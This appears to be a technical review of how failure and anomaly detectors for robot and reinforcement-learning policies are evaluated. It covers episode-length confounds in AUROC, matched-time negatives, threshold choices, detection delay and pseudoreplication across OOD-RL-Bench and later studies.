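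A rule based only on elapsed time does even better. Ahmed and colleagues consider one that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. If every failure runs to the time limit, this rule has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 95%, for a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. Its weakness appears only in its detection delay, which was 49 to 158 steps from the start of the failure, compared with 10 to 28 for their detector.

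Li and colleagues' detectors measure how much a robot's planned actions change from one plan to the next, or when the researchers reword the instruction, alter the image or disturb the network. To measure how much of the detectors' AUROC came from episode length, they scored 500 episodes once in full and once on only the first five planning steps, which every episode reached.

| Detector | AUROC, whole episode | AUROC, first five planning steps |
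|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Altered image | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Disturbed network | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Successive plans | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Number of planning steps alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Only 14 of these episodes failed, so the figures in the right-hand column are too uncertain to show that the detectors have no skill. But the near-perfect ones in the middle column aren't evidence of skill either.

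Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by cutting all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one. With episodes cut this way, their two detectors averaged AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on new tasks in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. One simulated benchmark had 10 tasks with 50 episodes each, and another had 8 tasks with 100 each. On the real robot, they ran 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and all attempts at a task had the same length. The best AUROC on new tasks for the real robot was only 0.64.

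Cutting episodes short hides late failures from the detector. Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames in two tasks. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.72 when a robot had to press a bell, a task where the failures were already visible in those frames. The AUROC was 0.58 when two arms had to lift a pot, because most failures came later.

Li and colleagues therefore also used risk sets, an idea from survival analysis. At each planning step, they compared only the episodes that were still running, using the scores up to that step. These episodes have all lasted equally long, so length can't separate failures from successes. In a harder test with 51 failures in 500 episodes, rewording the instruction was the only informative detector over the first seven planning steps, with an AUROC of about 0.6. By step 12, disturbing the network and comparing successive plans scored higher, at 0.70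 to 0.79. The best detector depends on how early the operator needs the warning. The late figures are less certain because most of the successes had finished by then, leaving only the slow ones for comparison.

Römer and colleagues add up scores over a recent window instead of the whole episode. They found that whole-episode totals could be more accurate but were much slower to detect failures, and that these totals worked best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes. A window reduces the advantage gained from longer failures but doesn't remove it, because a longer episode still contains more windows from which to take the maximum.

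Scoring single steps doesn't remove it either, because most steps late in a test set belong to failed episodes. But scoring by step can change how detectors rank. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 500 episodes for each of three VLAs and marked by hand where the robot first went wrong. For one VLA on new tasks, a detector called LogpZO had an AUROC of 0.81 per episode and 0.75 per step, while a version of STAC had 0.73 per episode and 0.84 per step.

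### Alarms about harmless novelty

If a robot succeeds in unfamiliar surroundings, any alarm in that episode counts as false. *EqC* (2026) defends this rule by arguing that a false alarm makes a person take over from a robot that did not need help.

The rule can make a perfect novelty detector look useless. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in every episode with a bumped camera and in no others. Xu and colleagues score normal and bumped episodes separately, so this detector would get a balanced accuracy of 50% on each set, because it gives the same verdict for every episode in the set.

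If normal and altered episodes were mixed in equal numbers, a perfect novelty detector's score would depend on the robot's policy. In the task of moving a can, both of Xu and colleagues' policies succeeded in 98% of normal episodes. With the camera bumped, the first succeeded in 84% and the second in 95%. The detector would have a balanced accuracy of 71% with the first policy and 61% with the second. The second score is lower because that policy succeeds more often with the camera bumped, so more of the detector's alarms are false.

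Römer and colleagues test this distinction by changing objects and starting positions, then separating the novel episodes that succeeded from those that failed. A detector that measures the distance from familiar observations had a TNR of 0.24, so it flagged about three quarters of the successes. FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain about its actions, which helps to filter out harmless novelty. It had a TPR of 0.91 and a TNR of 0.65. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, the TPR rose to 1.00 and the TNR fell to 0.05.

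Task success is a crude label. Xu and colleagues observe that many successful runs in changed conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Ma and colleagues mark stretches in which a robot goes wrong and then recovers. An alarm during such a stretch counts as correct when they score single steps, but as false when they score the whole episode, because the robot succeeds in the end.

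An episode's label is harder to interpret when an alarm triggers a rescue. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, an alarm makes the robot back up and try again. The detector missed very few failures, with only 29 of 30,000 episodes failing without an alarm. But when a robot succeeds after a rescue, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded anyway, or therefore how many alarms were false. Most of the other studies avoid this problem by recording episodes without intervention and running the detectors on them afterwards.

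## OOD-RL-Bench: comparing scores at the same point in the episode

In the robot studies, failed episodes lasted longer than successful ones, which made detectors look better than they were. Every episode in OOD-RL-Bench has 500 steps, but the anomalous steps are always the last 334, so a score that only rises with time can still look like a good detector. Mittag and colleagues measured this advantage and removed it by comparing anomalous steps with clean steps from the same part of the episode.

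They tested eight detectors on a single trained moon-lander policy. The detectors learned from 30 clean episodes, and the test had 20 perturbed episodes for each of nine anomalies. Five of the anomalies alter a finished recording:

- noise on all readings
- readings that drop to zero
- readings shuffled in time
- a regime switch, which moves all readings to a new range
- observation delay, where readings arrive up to ten steps late

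The other four act during the flight and so change where the lander goes:

- a stuck actuator, which repeats an old engine command
- dynamics scaling, which multiplies every movement by a constant
- action-conditioned dynamics, which scales movements only when the policy calls for the main engine
- gradual drift, in which the scaling builds up over 200 steps

The PEDM and ensemble disagreement detectors use learned models of the lander's motion. The time-series features detector compares statistics of the most recent readings with those from clean flights. Kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder each measure how unusual a single state is. The other two are CUSUM and Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly the flight moves away from similar stretches of clean flights.

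### Detecting a fault that isn't there

Clean scores often drift during an episode. Mittag and colleagues note that the errors of learned models typically rise late in an episode, particularly near its end or when the agent makes contact with something. If the clean scores come from the steps before onset, this rise counts as detection. A detector that used the step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1.00 for every anomaly, even one of zero strength.

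The null test measures how much a detector's AUROC benefits from drift in its score over the episode. It labels every step from 166 on in clean episodes as anomalous, although nothing happened, and computes AUROC as usual. A score without drift should get about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector got 0.812 and PEDM 0.675, while ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, time-series features and CUSUM got between 0.637 and 0.669.

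The Lyapunov detector's ordinary AUROC averaged 0.901 over the nine anomalies, which is 0.401 above chance. On flights without any fault, it was already 0.312 above chance.

Drift can also work against a detector. Kernel density had a null AUROC of 0.376, so its clean scores tended to fall during the episode. A fault would have to raise its scores enough to offset that fall before its AUROC could exceed 0.5. Comparing steps after onset with steps before it therefore favours some detectors and penalises others. The problem extends beyond this lander. In the group's later study of six environments, eight of 15 detectors, including PEDM, significantly separated the false labels on clean episodes.

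Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found a similar problem with recordings of unequal length. Bedi scored 80 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a bowl. In 64 of them, the gripper let go too early. These defective recordings ran for 500 steps and the good ones for about 325. Five of eight quality scores separated the two groups perfectly. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROCs of those five fell to between 0.44 and 0.76. A score based on when the gripper opened moved from seventh place to first, although its AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.804.

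### Subtracting the drift, or matching it

One correction subtracts what the detector scored on clean episodes:

adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Applied to the averages, this gives the Lyapunov detector 0.589 and PEDM, whose raw AUROC was 0.935, 0.760.

Raw AUROC can't exceed 1, so the adjusted score can't exceed 1.5 minus the null AUROC. PEDM could reach at most 0.825, even if every anomalous score were higher than every clean score. Kernel density would reach 1 with a raw AUROC of only 0.876. Because these maximums differ so much, adjusted scores are a poor basis for ranking detectors, and Mittag and colleagues offer the formula only as a diagnostic.

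OOD-RL-Bench uses matched-time negatives for its main comparison. Each perturbed episode has a clean twin with the same random seed. If the anomaly alters a recording, the twin is the original recording. If the fault acts during the flight, the twin is a second flight without the fault. AUROC compares the perturbed episode's 334 scores after onset with the twin's scores on the same 334 steps.

The clock gets 0.5 under this rule, because its scores in the two episodes are identical. The Lyapunov detector falls from 0.901 to 0.539, barely above chance. PEDM falls only from 0.935 to 0.874.

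A ten-step episode shows how the three versions differ. If the clean scores are 1 to 10 in order and the onset is at step 6, the null AUROC is 1.00.

| Effect of the fault on each score | Scores after onset | Raw AUROC | Adjusted AUROC | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adds 0.5 | 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Adds 5 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

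Raw AUROC is perfect even when there is no fault, and subtracting the null AUROC hides a fault that a threshold of 11 would catch. Only matched-time AUROC distinguishes the three cases.

The AUROC in the middle row is only 0.60, even though every anomalous score there is higher than the twin's score at the same step. Matching puts the same steps in both groups, but AUROC still compares every anomalous step with every clean one. The anomalous score of 6.5 at step 6 is higher than the twin's 6 at that step but lower than the twin's 7, 8, 9 and 10 at later steps. The low AUROC is fair to a detector with a constant threshold, because a threshold low enough to catch the 6.5 would also flag those later clean steps.

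A time-varying threshold, like those in the robot studies, could exploit the difference without needing a twin. Römer and colleagues found that their robot failure detector was more accurate with time-varying thresholds than with a constant one, but the constant one raised fewer false alarms. They note that a robot in new conditions may do parts of a task in a different order or at a different pace, so the same step number may no longer correspond to the same stage of the task.

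Matching also makes the two groups equal in size, so random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5 instead of 0.67. On this measure, PEDM's lead over time-series features nearly disappears (0.851 against 0.847).

### When the two flights part

When the anomaly alters a recording, the perturbed episode and its twin show the same flight, so any difference in scores comes from the altered readings. With the four live faults, the flights are the same only until the onset. A stuck engine soon pushes the lander off its original path, the policy reacts to the new position, and 100 steps later the two landers may be in very different states.

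Matched-time AUROC then reflects the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself. On the stuck actuator, kernel density had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors, at 0.919, even though its only input is the lander's state, which includes nothing about the engines. It scored well because the fault quickly carried the lander into unusual states, and Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding that it identifies actuator faults. PEDM's input does include actions, but only the ones the policy commanded, so it too can detect the fault only from where the lander ends up.

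This may not matter to an operator, since a lander in an unfamiliar situation warrants an alarm whatever the cause. But it can make the comparison misleading. If a mild fault only delays touchdown by 50 steps, the comparison for those steps is between a lander in the air and one on the ground. A detector that always scores flying higher than standing would then look more accurate, while one that scores standing higher would look less accurate. Yet the first detector would give the same scores to a healthy lander that landed late. Matching by step removes the drift only if both episodes go through the same stages at about the same time.

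### First on AUROC, last on delay

The table gives each detector's averages over the nine anomalies.

| Detector | Null AUROC | Matched-time AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives | Mean delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.675 | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.376 | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
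| Autoencoder | 0.457 | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM ranks first on matched-time AUROC but last on detection delay, averaging 271.9 steps out of a possible 334. Across the eight detectors, matched-time AUROC and detection speed are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.05).

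The fourth column is the false positive rate at 95% true positives. To compute it, the scorer finds the highest threshold that still flags at least 95% of the anomalous steps, then counts the share of the twin's steps that reach it. A perfect detector gets 0 and an uninformative one about 0.95. PEDM's 0.378 means that flagging nearly all anomalous steps would also flag 38% of clean ones on average. This column ranks the detectors in the same order as the AUROC, except that Mahalanobis distance and Lyapunov divergence swap places by a margin of 0.001.

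Research on detecting novel images often uses this measure too, but sometimes with the positive and negative classes swapped. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal images as the positives. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of them, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, and reports the share of novel images that are also accepted, which is the miss rate. OOD-RL-Bench instead fixes the miss rate at 5% and measures false alarms.

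The two versions can rank the same detectors differently. Suppose one detector gives half of the anomalous steps extremely high scores and the other half ordinary scores, while another gives every anomalous step the same score, which 30% of clean steps reach.

| Measure | Half extreme, half ordinary | All slightly raised |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| False positives at 95% true positives (OOD-RL-Bench) | 90% | 30% |
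| Misses at 5% false alarms (image version) | 47.5% | 100% |

The second detector scores far better on the benchmark's version. But with a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of clean steps, it would never raise an alarm after the onset, while the first would usually raise one within a step or two. One alarm is enough to stop a machine, so an operator seldom needs a detector to flag 95% of the steps.

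Li and colleagues report a similar measure for robot failures, the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 80% of them. Over the first five planning steps, their altered-image detector had a lower false alarm rate than their reworded-instruction detector (64% against 68%), even though its AUROC was worse (0.512 against 0.600). Neither false alarm rate is far from the 80% that random scores would give.

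In OOD-RL-Bench, AUROC and delay agree on the easier anomalies. For noise, dropped readings and shuffled readings, time-series features had both the highest AUROC (at least 0.998) and the shortest delay (less than one step). For the regime switch, kernel density had the highest AUROC, and both it and Mahalanobis distance raised the alarm at once. On the other five anomalies, the detector with the highest AUROC was never the fastest:

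| Anomaly | Highest AUROC | AUROC | Delay | Fastest detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 32.1 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | Time-series features | 0.899 | 26.9 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | Time-series features | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | Time-series features | 0.533 | 72.6 |
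| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | CUSUM | 0.470 | 145.9 |

Dynamics scaling, which makes every movement of the lander 2.2 times its normal size, is the clearest case. The two detectors have similar AUROCs, but PEDM's mean detection delay is eleven times as long. Since a miss counts as 334 steps, PEDM's mean of 297.3 is close to what it would get by raising an immediate alarm in two of the 20 episodes and missing the fault in the other 18. For action-conditioned dynamics, the mean of 334.0 indicates that it never raised an alarm.

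### Thresholds set by different rules

Part of this split comes from the thresholds. Mittag and colleagues set most detectors' thresholds at a high percentile of their scores on clean data, but set PEDM's at its highest score on held-out clean data. They explain that many of PEDM's anomalous scores are higher than the twin's scores at the same steps but stay below this threshold until late in the episode.

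The two rules lead to very different false alarm rates. Suppose the held-out data are ten episodes, or 5,000 steps. If clean scores are exchangeable, a new one exceeds the highest of the 5,000 about 0.02% of the time and the 95th percentile 5% of the time, 250 times as often. With misses counted as 334 steps, an alarm that fired at random at these rates would have a mean delay of about 323 steps at the first and 19 at the second. PEDM's delay of 271.9 steps would then be better than chance for its threshold, while a detector with a delay of 49.2 steps could be slower than chance for its own.

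A maximum also depends on a single step. One jolt at touchdown in one clean episode could raise the threshold above the scores that most faults produce. Something like this may have happened with PEDM, because it separated at least one anomaly almost perfectly, with a false positive rate of 0.8% at 95% true positives, yet its mean delay was at least 115 steps on every anomaly.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives is measured at the other end of the threshold range. For dynamics scaling, PEDM's was 17%. A threshold that flags 95% of the 334 anomalous steps misses at most 16 of them, so the delay is at most 16 steps. PEDM could therefore have been faster than time-series features, which took 26.9 steps, but it would have raised a false alarm on about one clean step in six. At its actual threshold, it had hardly any false alarms and took 297.3 steps. We can't tell from either result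 how fast it would be at a false alarm rate between these extremes, where an operator would probably want to run it.

Mittag and colleagues conclude that ranking quality and alarm timing are separate properties of a detector. They are right, but a comparison at unequal false alarm rates can't show how much the two differ for PEDM. In their later study, which set nearly all thresholds at the 95th percentile, PEDM's mean delay was 12.5 steps, but the environments and the set of anomalies were different.

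Some of the short delays are also doubtful, because the clean twin might have set off an alarm about as soon. CUSUM was the fastest detector of action-conditioned dynamics, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its scores were no higher than on the clean twin. A random alarm on about 0.6% of steps would have the same mean delay of 145.9 steps. Time-series features had an AUROC of 0.533 on observation delay and detected it in 72.6 steps, as quickly as a random alarm on 1.3% of steps would.

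Drift can still shorten the measured delay, because Mittag and colleagues apply matching to AUROC and the false positive rate but measure delay on the perturbed episode alone. Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean steps, or 25 per episode, and its scores drift upwards so strongly that all 25 alarms come after the onset at step 166. It then has no false alarms before the onset and flags 7.5% of the steps after it, whether or not there is a fault. If those alarms are scattered at random, its mean delay is about 12 steps. Timing the first alarm after step 166 in the clean twin too would reveal the effect of drift and take little extra work, since the twin's scores already exist.

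### One policy and twenty episodes

With 20 episodes per anomaly, a single episode can change a mean delay by up to 334/20, or 16.7 steps. This is too little to affect the comparison on dynamics scaling, where the delays differ by 270 steps. But on the stuck actuator, Mahalanobis distance detected the fault only 13.2 steps sooner on average than kernel density, and one missed fault could account for that difference.

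The other limit is that all flights come from one policy, which more episodes would not change. Another policy might descend faster or use its engines differently, and the detectors would then learn a different version of normal flight. In their later study, Mittag and colleagues therefore trained ten policies per environment, fitted the detectors separately to each, and counted each policy as one observation. Confidence intervals computed by resampling only a single policy's episodes leave out the differences between policies.

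The later study includes the moon lander and eight of the nine anomalies, so its results can be used to check the original ranking. The original detectors rank in the same order as before by ten-policy AUROC averaged over those eight anomalies, from PEDM (0.84) and time-series features (0.81) down to CUSUM (0.55). Kernel density, ensemble disagreement and the autoencoder are within 0.004 of one another, so the order among those three means little.

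The figures for single anomalies changed more. On dynamics scaling, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 in the original study to 0.79 in the later one. Most of that drop probably reflects weaker faults, because the later study averages five severity levels. In the original study, PEDM's AUROC on this anomaly rose from 0.608 at the lowest of five severities to 0.927 at the highest, and the mean of the five was also 0.79.

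PEDM's first place also depends on which anomalies are averaged. On noise, dropped readings, the regime switch and the stuck actuator, time-series features led, with a mean AUROC of 0.913 across the ten policies against PEDM's 0.885. PEDM's overall lead comes from observation delay, dynamics scaling and gradual drift. In the original study, PEDM almost never raised an alarm on these three faults in time to be useful.

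## Fifteen detectors in six environments: delay at a common alarm rate

PEDM ranked last on detection delay in OOD-RL-Bench, where its threshold was much stricter than those of the other detectors. Mittag and colleagues later published a larger comparison in which nearly all detectors raise alarms on about 5% of clean steps, and PEDM is among the fastest.

The study compares a new detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), with fourteen others. ACTI uses one learned model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one. At each time step, it calculates the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods and measures how many standard deviations this difference is from its clean average at that step. The anomaly score is the mean of the last 20 results. Three of the other detectors are variants of ACTI. STI leaves out the actions, occupancy-only measures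 how unusual a combination of state and action is, and ACTI+O averages the ACTI and occupancy scores.

### Choosing the faults before running the detectors

The six environments are the moon lander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout. Episodes last 500 steps on the lander and Acrobot and 1,000 steps in the other four, with the onset a third of the way through. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment. For each policy, they recorded 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to learn the clean average at each step, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing.

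Choosing the strength of a fault after seeing the results can favour one detector, even unintentionally. Mittag and colleagues therefore measured how much each fault changed the recorded data at many settings, without running any detector. They then chose five levels, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could produce. They dropped a fault from an environment if, for example, its effect shrank at higher settings or it had too few distinct levels.

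Thirty-nine of the 54 combinations of fault and environment passed. Only four faults passed in all six environments: noise, dropped readings, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. The main results cover these four. The original plan required six shared faults, and Mittag and colleagues lowered the requirement to four before they tested any detector.

This choice leaves out some faults that PEDM detects better than ACTI does. In the appendix, PEDM has the higher AUROC for observation delay on the lander (0.733 against about 0.68) and for gradual drift (0.729 against 0.724). On the four shared faults, ACTI leads in every environment, by 0.104 in Breakout, just under 0.05 on the lander and Acrobot, and 0.007 to 0.021 on the three robots.

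### PEDM with an ordinary threshold

The threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores for every detector except DEXTER+C. All AUROCs use matched-time negatives, and all figures are averages over the four faults, five strengths and six environments.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps with an alarm | False positives at 95% true positives | Mean delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 5.0% | 0.128 | 11.1 |
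| Forward reconstruction error | 0.911 | 5.0% | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 4.9% | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| ACTI+O | 0.957 | 5.0% | 0.130 | 15.9 |
| STI | 0.949 | 5.0% | 0.150 | 17.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 4.9% | 0.345 | 27.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 4.9% | 0.329 | 30.7 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 4.9% | 0.221 | 38.9 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 4.9% | 0.206 | 46.4 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 4.7% | 0.608 | 47.2 |
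| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 5.1% | 0.385 | 53.1 |
| Occupancy-only | 0.862 | 5.0% | 0.350 | 59.9 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 4.2% | 0.285 | 131.8 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 5.1% | 0.505 | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 5.0% | 0.829 | 225.3 |

ACTI's AUROC is 0.041 higher than PEDM's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.037 to 0.044. ACTI's detection delay is 1.4 steps shorter, but this difference is not significant because the interval runs from 3.5 steps shorter to 0.7 steps longer.

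PEDM's mean delay of 12.5 steps is far shorter than the 271.9 steps that Mittag and colleagues measured for it on the lander in OOD-RL-Bench. The two studies used different threshold rules, environments, policies and sets of anomalies. Each environment has a sixth of the weight in the published average, so PEDM's mean delay on the lander can be at most 6 × 12.5, or 75 steps, even if it detected every fault elsewhere immediately. In OOD-RL-Bench it took at least 115 steps on every anomaly, including the four that both studies used. The new environments and the smaller set of anomalies therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Weaker faults would normally lengthen the delay, so the threshold is the most likely cause.

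AUROC and detection speed also agree much better here than in OOD-RL-Bench. For the eight detectors in both studies, the rank correlation between AUROC and speed rises from −0.05 in OOD-RL-Bench to 0.86 here. PEDM alone caused part of the earlier disagreement, since without it the OOD-RL-Bench correlation would have been 0.43.

### Ten detectors slower than a random alarm

Mittag and colleagues don't compare these delays with chance. An alarm that goes off at random on 5% of steps has a mean delay of 0.95/0.05, or 19 steps. Ten of the fifteen detectors are slower than that, even though all ten have an AUROC above 0.6.

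One reason is that their false alarms probably come in runs. Suppose an alarm ignores the fault and is on for 5% of steps, in runs that last r steps on average. The silences between runs must then average 19r steps. The onset falls in a silence 95% of the time. If a silence is equally likely to end at every step, the remaining wait also averages 19r steps, however long the silence has already lasted. The mean delay is therefore

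0.95 × 19r ≈ 18r

Independent alarms sometimes fall on adjacent steps, so their runs average 1.05 steps, which gives the familiar 19 steps. Schmid and Schöne (1997), in *Some properties of the EWMA control chart in the presence of autocorrelation*, proved a related result for control charts that average recent measurements. A long wait for the first false alarm is more likely when Gaussian measurements are positively correlated than when they are independent.

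The other reason is that missed faults count toward the mean delay. If a long gap between alarms lasts until the episode ends, the delay is the time left after the fault, about 334 steps on the lander and Acrobot and 667 in the other environments. The table shows the result for alarms that don't depend on the fault, averaged over the six environments.

| Average run of alarms | Average silence | Mean delay, misses counted as time left | Faults missed |
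|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 steps (independent) | 20 steps | 19 steps | 0% |
| 3 steps | 57 steps | 54 steps | 0.1% |
| 10 steps | 190 steps | 167 steps | 7% |
| 20 steps | 380 steps | 270 steps | 24% |
| Whole episodes | None within an episode | 528 steps | 95% |

All five alarms have the same per-step false alarm rate. Scores that average or accumulate over many steps can easily produce runs of ten steps or more, which makes CUSUM's delay of 182.5 steps less surprising.

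A few misses also greatly increase the mean delay of an otherwise fast detector. If a detector takes 10 steps to detect each fault it catches and misses 6.7% of faults, spread evenly over the environments, its mean delay is 46.4 steps, the same as DEXTER's. A detector that finds three of every four faults at once and takes 186 steps on the other would have about the same mean. For most faults, either detector would be far more useful than a random alarm. Mittag and colleagues report neither the share of misses nor the delay for each fault, so we can't tell from the mean which description fits DEXTER.

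*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports both parts for a similar task. The detectors process a language model's text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and should raise an alarm when the text starts to include made-up content. At a common rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best detector raised an alarm 11 to 13 tokens after onset, counting only the onsets it caught. But every detector caught fewer than a third of the onsets, and the delay was 56 to 66 tokens when misses were counted.

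Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) handle misses another way, by applying survival analysis to delays in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*. At each delay, they take the episodes that are still running without an alarm and compute the share that raise one. Multiplying together the shares that stay silent gives a curve of the probability of no alarm so far, and the area under the curve is the mean delay. Suppose three episodes raise alarms after 10, 10 and 100 steps, and a fourth ends without one after 20. Averaging only the detections gives 40 steps, and counting the miss as 20 gives 35. The survival estimate is 55, because half of the episodes are still silent after step 10 and the only one that continues past step 20 stays silent until step 100.

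Within one of the six environments, this would give the same mean as the censored average, because every episode ends the same number of steps after the onset. The curve would still show whether a mean of 46 steps comes from many slow alarms or from a few misses.

Delays below 19 steps also need care, because false alarms can shorten them. If false alarms fall independently on 5% of steps, a detector that always needs 21 steps to respond has a recorded mean delay of 12.5 steps, and one that always needs 17 has a recorded mean of 11.1. A real difference of four steps would then appear as 1.4. PEDM and ACTI have these same recorded delays, 12.5 and 11.1, so comparing them at a stricter threshold could reveal a difference, in either direction, that the 5% rate hides.

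The clean twins could provide a better baseline than the 19-step calculation, because the wait for the first alarm in a twin would reflect any runs or drift in the detector's scores.

### DEXTER with and without accumulation

DEXTER and DEXTER+C, which runs CUSUM on DEXTER's scores, have nearly the same AUROC (0.905 and 0.900), but their delays are 46.4 and 131.8 steps. Adding CUSUM raises AUROC on Acrobot, HalfCheetah and Ant and lowers it on the other three environments.

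A running total can have a high AUROC and still be slow to detect a fault, because a late start lowers AUROC only slightly when the fault is long. If the first 60 of 334 anomalous scores are no better than chance and the rest are perfect, AUROC is still 0.91.

The threshold adds to the delay. DEXTER's threshold is the 95th percentile of single-step scores, while DEXTER+C's is the 95th percentile of the highest totals from 20 clean episodes, one per episode. With 20 values, this percentile lies close to the second highest. The highest total in a new clean episode has about a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding that value, so DEXTER+C should raise a false alarm in roughly one clean episode in ten.

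Yet the alarm is on for 4.2% of clean steps, almost as high a share as for DEXTER. The two figures are consistent if the alarm stays on for about 44% of the steps in the few clean episodes that trigger it. DEXTER's alarms are probably much more spread out. Even if they came in 20-step runs at random times, about 75% of 500-step clean episodes and 93% of 1,000-step ones would contain at least one alarm.

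The two delays are therefore comparable only for an operator who cares about the number of alarm steps. If the first alarm in an episode stops the machine, DEXTER+C's longer delay comes with far fewer unnecessary stops. The results don't show which detector would be faster at the same per-episode false-alarm rate. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues reported delays of about 50 steps for DEXTER+C at a stricter target of one false alarm in 100 episodes. The results here make those delays harder to explain, but the 2024 environments were different, and each miss counted as only about 200 steps.

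### What smoothing costs

Averaging over 20 steps makes ACTI's scores less noisy, but just after a fault begins, most of the scores in the average are from before the fault. At the middle fault strength, increasing the window from 1 step to 20 raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The 6.2-step delay is shorter than the 11.1 steps in the main table because the table's figure also includes the weaker faults.

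Whether a four-step delay is acceptable depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose clean scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises every score by 1. The 20-step average then has a standard deviation of 0.22 on clean steps, so its threshold can be much lower than the threshold for single-step scores.

| Clean steps with an alarm | Median delay, single scores | Median delay, 20-step average |
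|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 steps | At most 7 steps |
| 0.03% | 91 steps | At most 15 steps |

At a 5% alarm rate, a single score often crosses the threshold by chance soon after the onset, so waiting for more evidence only adds delay. At 0.03%, this rarely happens, and averaging is much faster. The extra delay that Mittag and colleagues measured for smoothing therefore applies to a lax threshold, and smoothing could shorten the delay at a strict one.

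In their other experiments with ACTI, changes in AUROC were a poor predictor of changes in delay. The smoothing and clean-average rows are for the middle fault strength, and the other rows average all five strengths.

| Change to the detector | Change in AUROC | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average 20 scores instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 steps |
| Use the clean average at each step instead of one overall average | +0.009 | −16.4 steps |
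| Include the agent's actions | +0.010 | −6.4 steps |
| Add the occupancy score | −0.001 | +4.7 steps |
| Leave out the backward model | +0.002 | −2.2 steps |

Using a separate clean average for each step improves AUROC by less than a quarter as much as smoothing does, but it shortens the detection delay by 16 steps. If clean scores rise late in an episode, the separate averages keep those late steps from raising the threshold, much like the time-varying thresholds for robots.

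The last row is evidence against the idea behind ACTI. Without the backward model, the detector is significantly faster, and its AUROC is not significantly different. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version, ACTI-Forward, which they tested as a control and did not count among the fifteen detectors.

### Why each policy counts once

In a pilot with a single policy, Mittag and colleagues compared the steps after onset with those before it. Including the agent's actions appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.010 with matched-time negatives and ten policies per environment.

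The two changes were made at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference each one caused, but drift is a plausible cause. In the later tests on clean episodes with false labels, ACTI significantly separated the steps labelled as anomalous from the others, while STI did not. If ACTI's scores also drifted upwards in the pilot, unmatched scoring would have favoured ACTI in this comparison.

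Results from a single policy can also be unrepresentative by chance. All of that policy's episodes depend on the same behavior, fitted detectors and thresholds, so counting them as independent observations would understate the uncertainty.

In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) describes the same mistake in network simulations, where students treat a million packets from one run as a million independent observations. This mistake is called pseudoreplication, and the remedy is to summarise each independent run in one number and compute the uncertainty from those numbers.

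The effect is easy to calculate for delays. With P policies and E episodes per policy, the standard error of the mean delay is

√(B/P + W/(P × E))

where B is the variance between policies and W the variance between episodes of the same policy. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 steps between policies and 20 between episodes. For 200 episodes from one policy, the standard error is 5.2 steps, but a calculation that treats the episodes as independent and ignores B gives only 1.4. For 20 episodes from each of ten policies, also 200 in all, it is 2.1.

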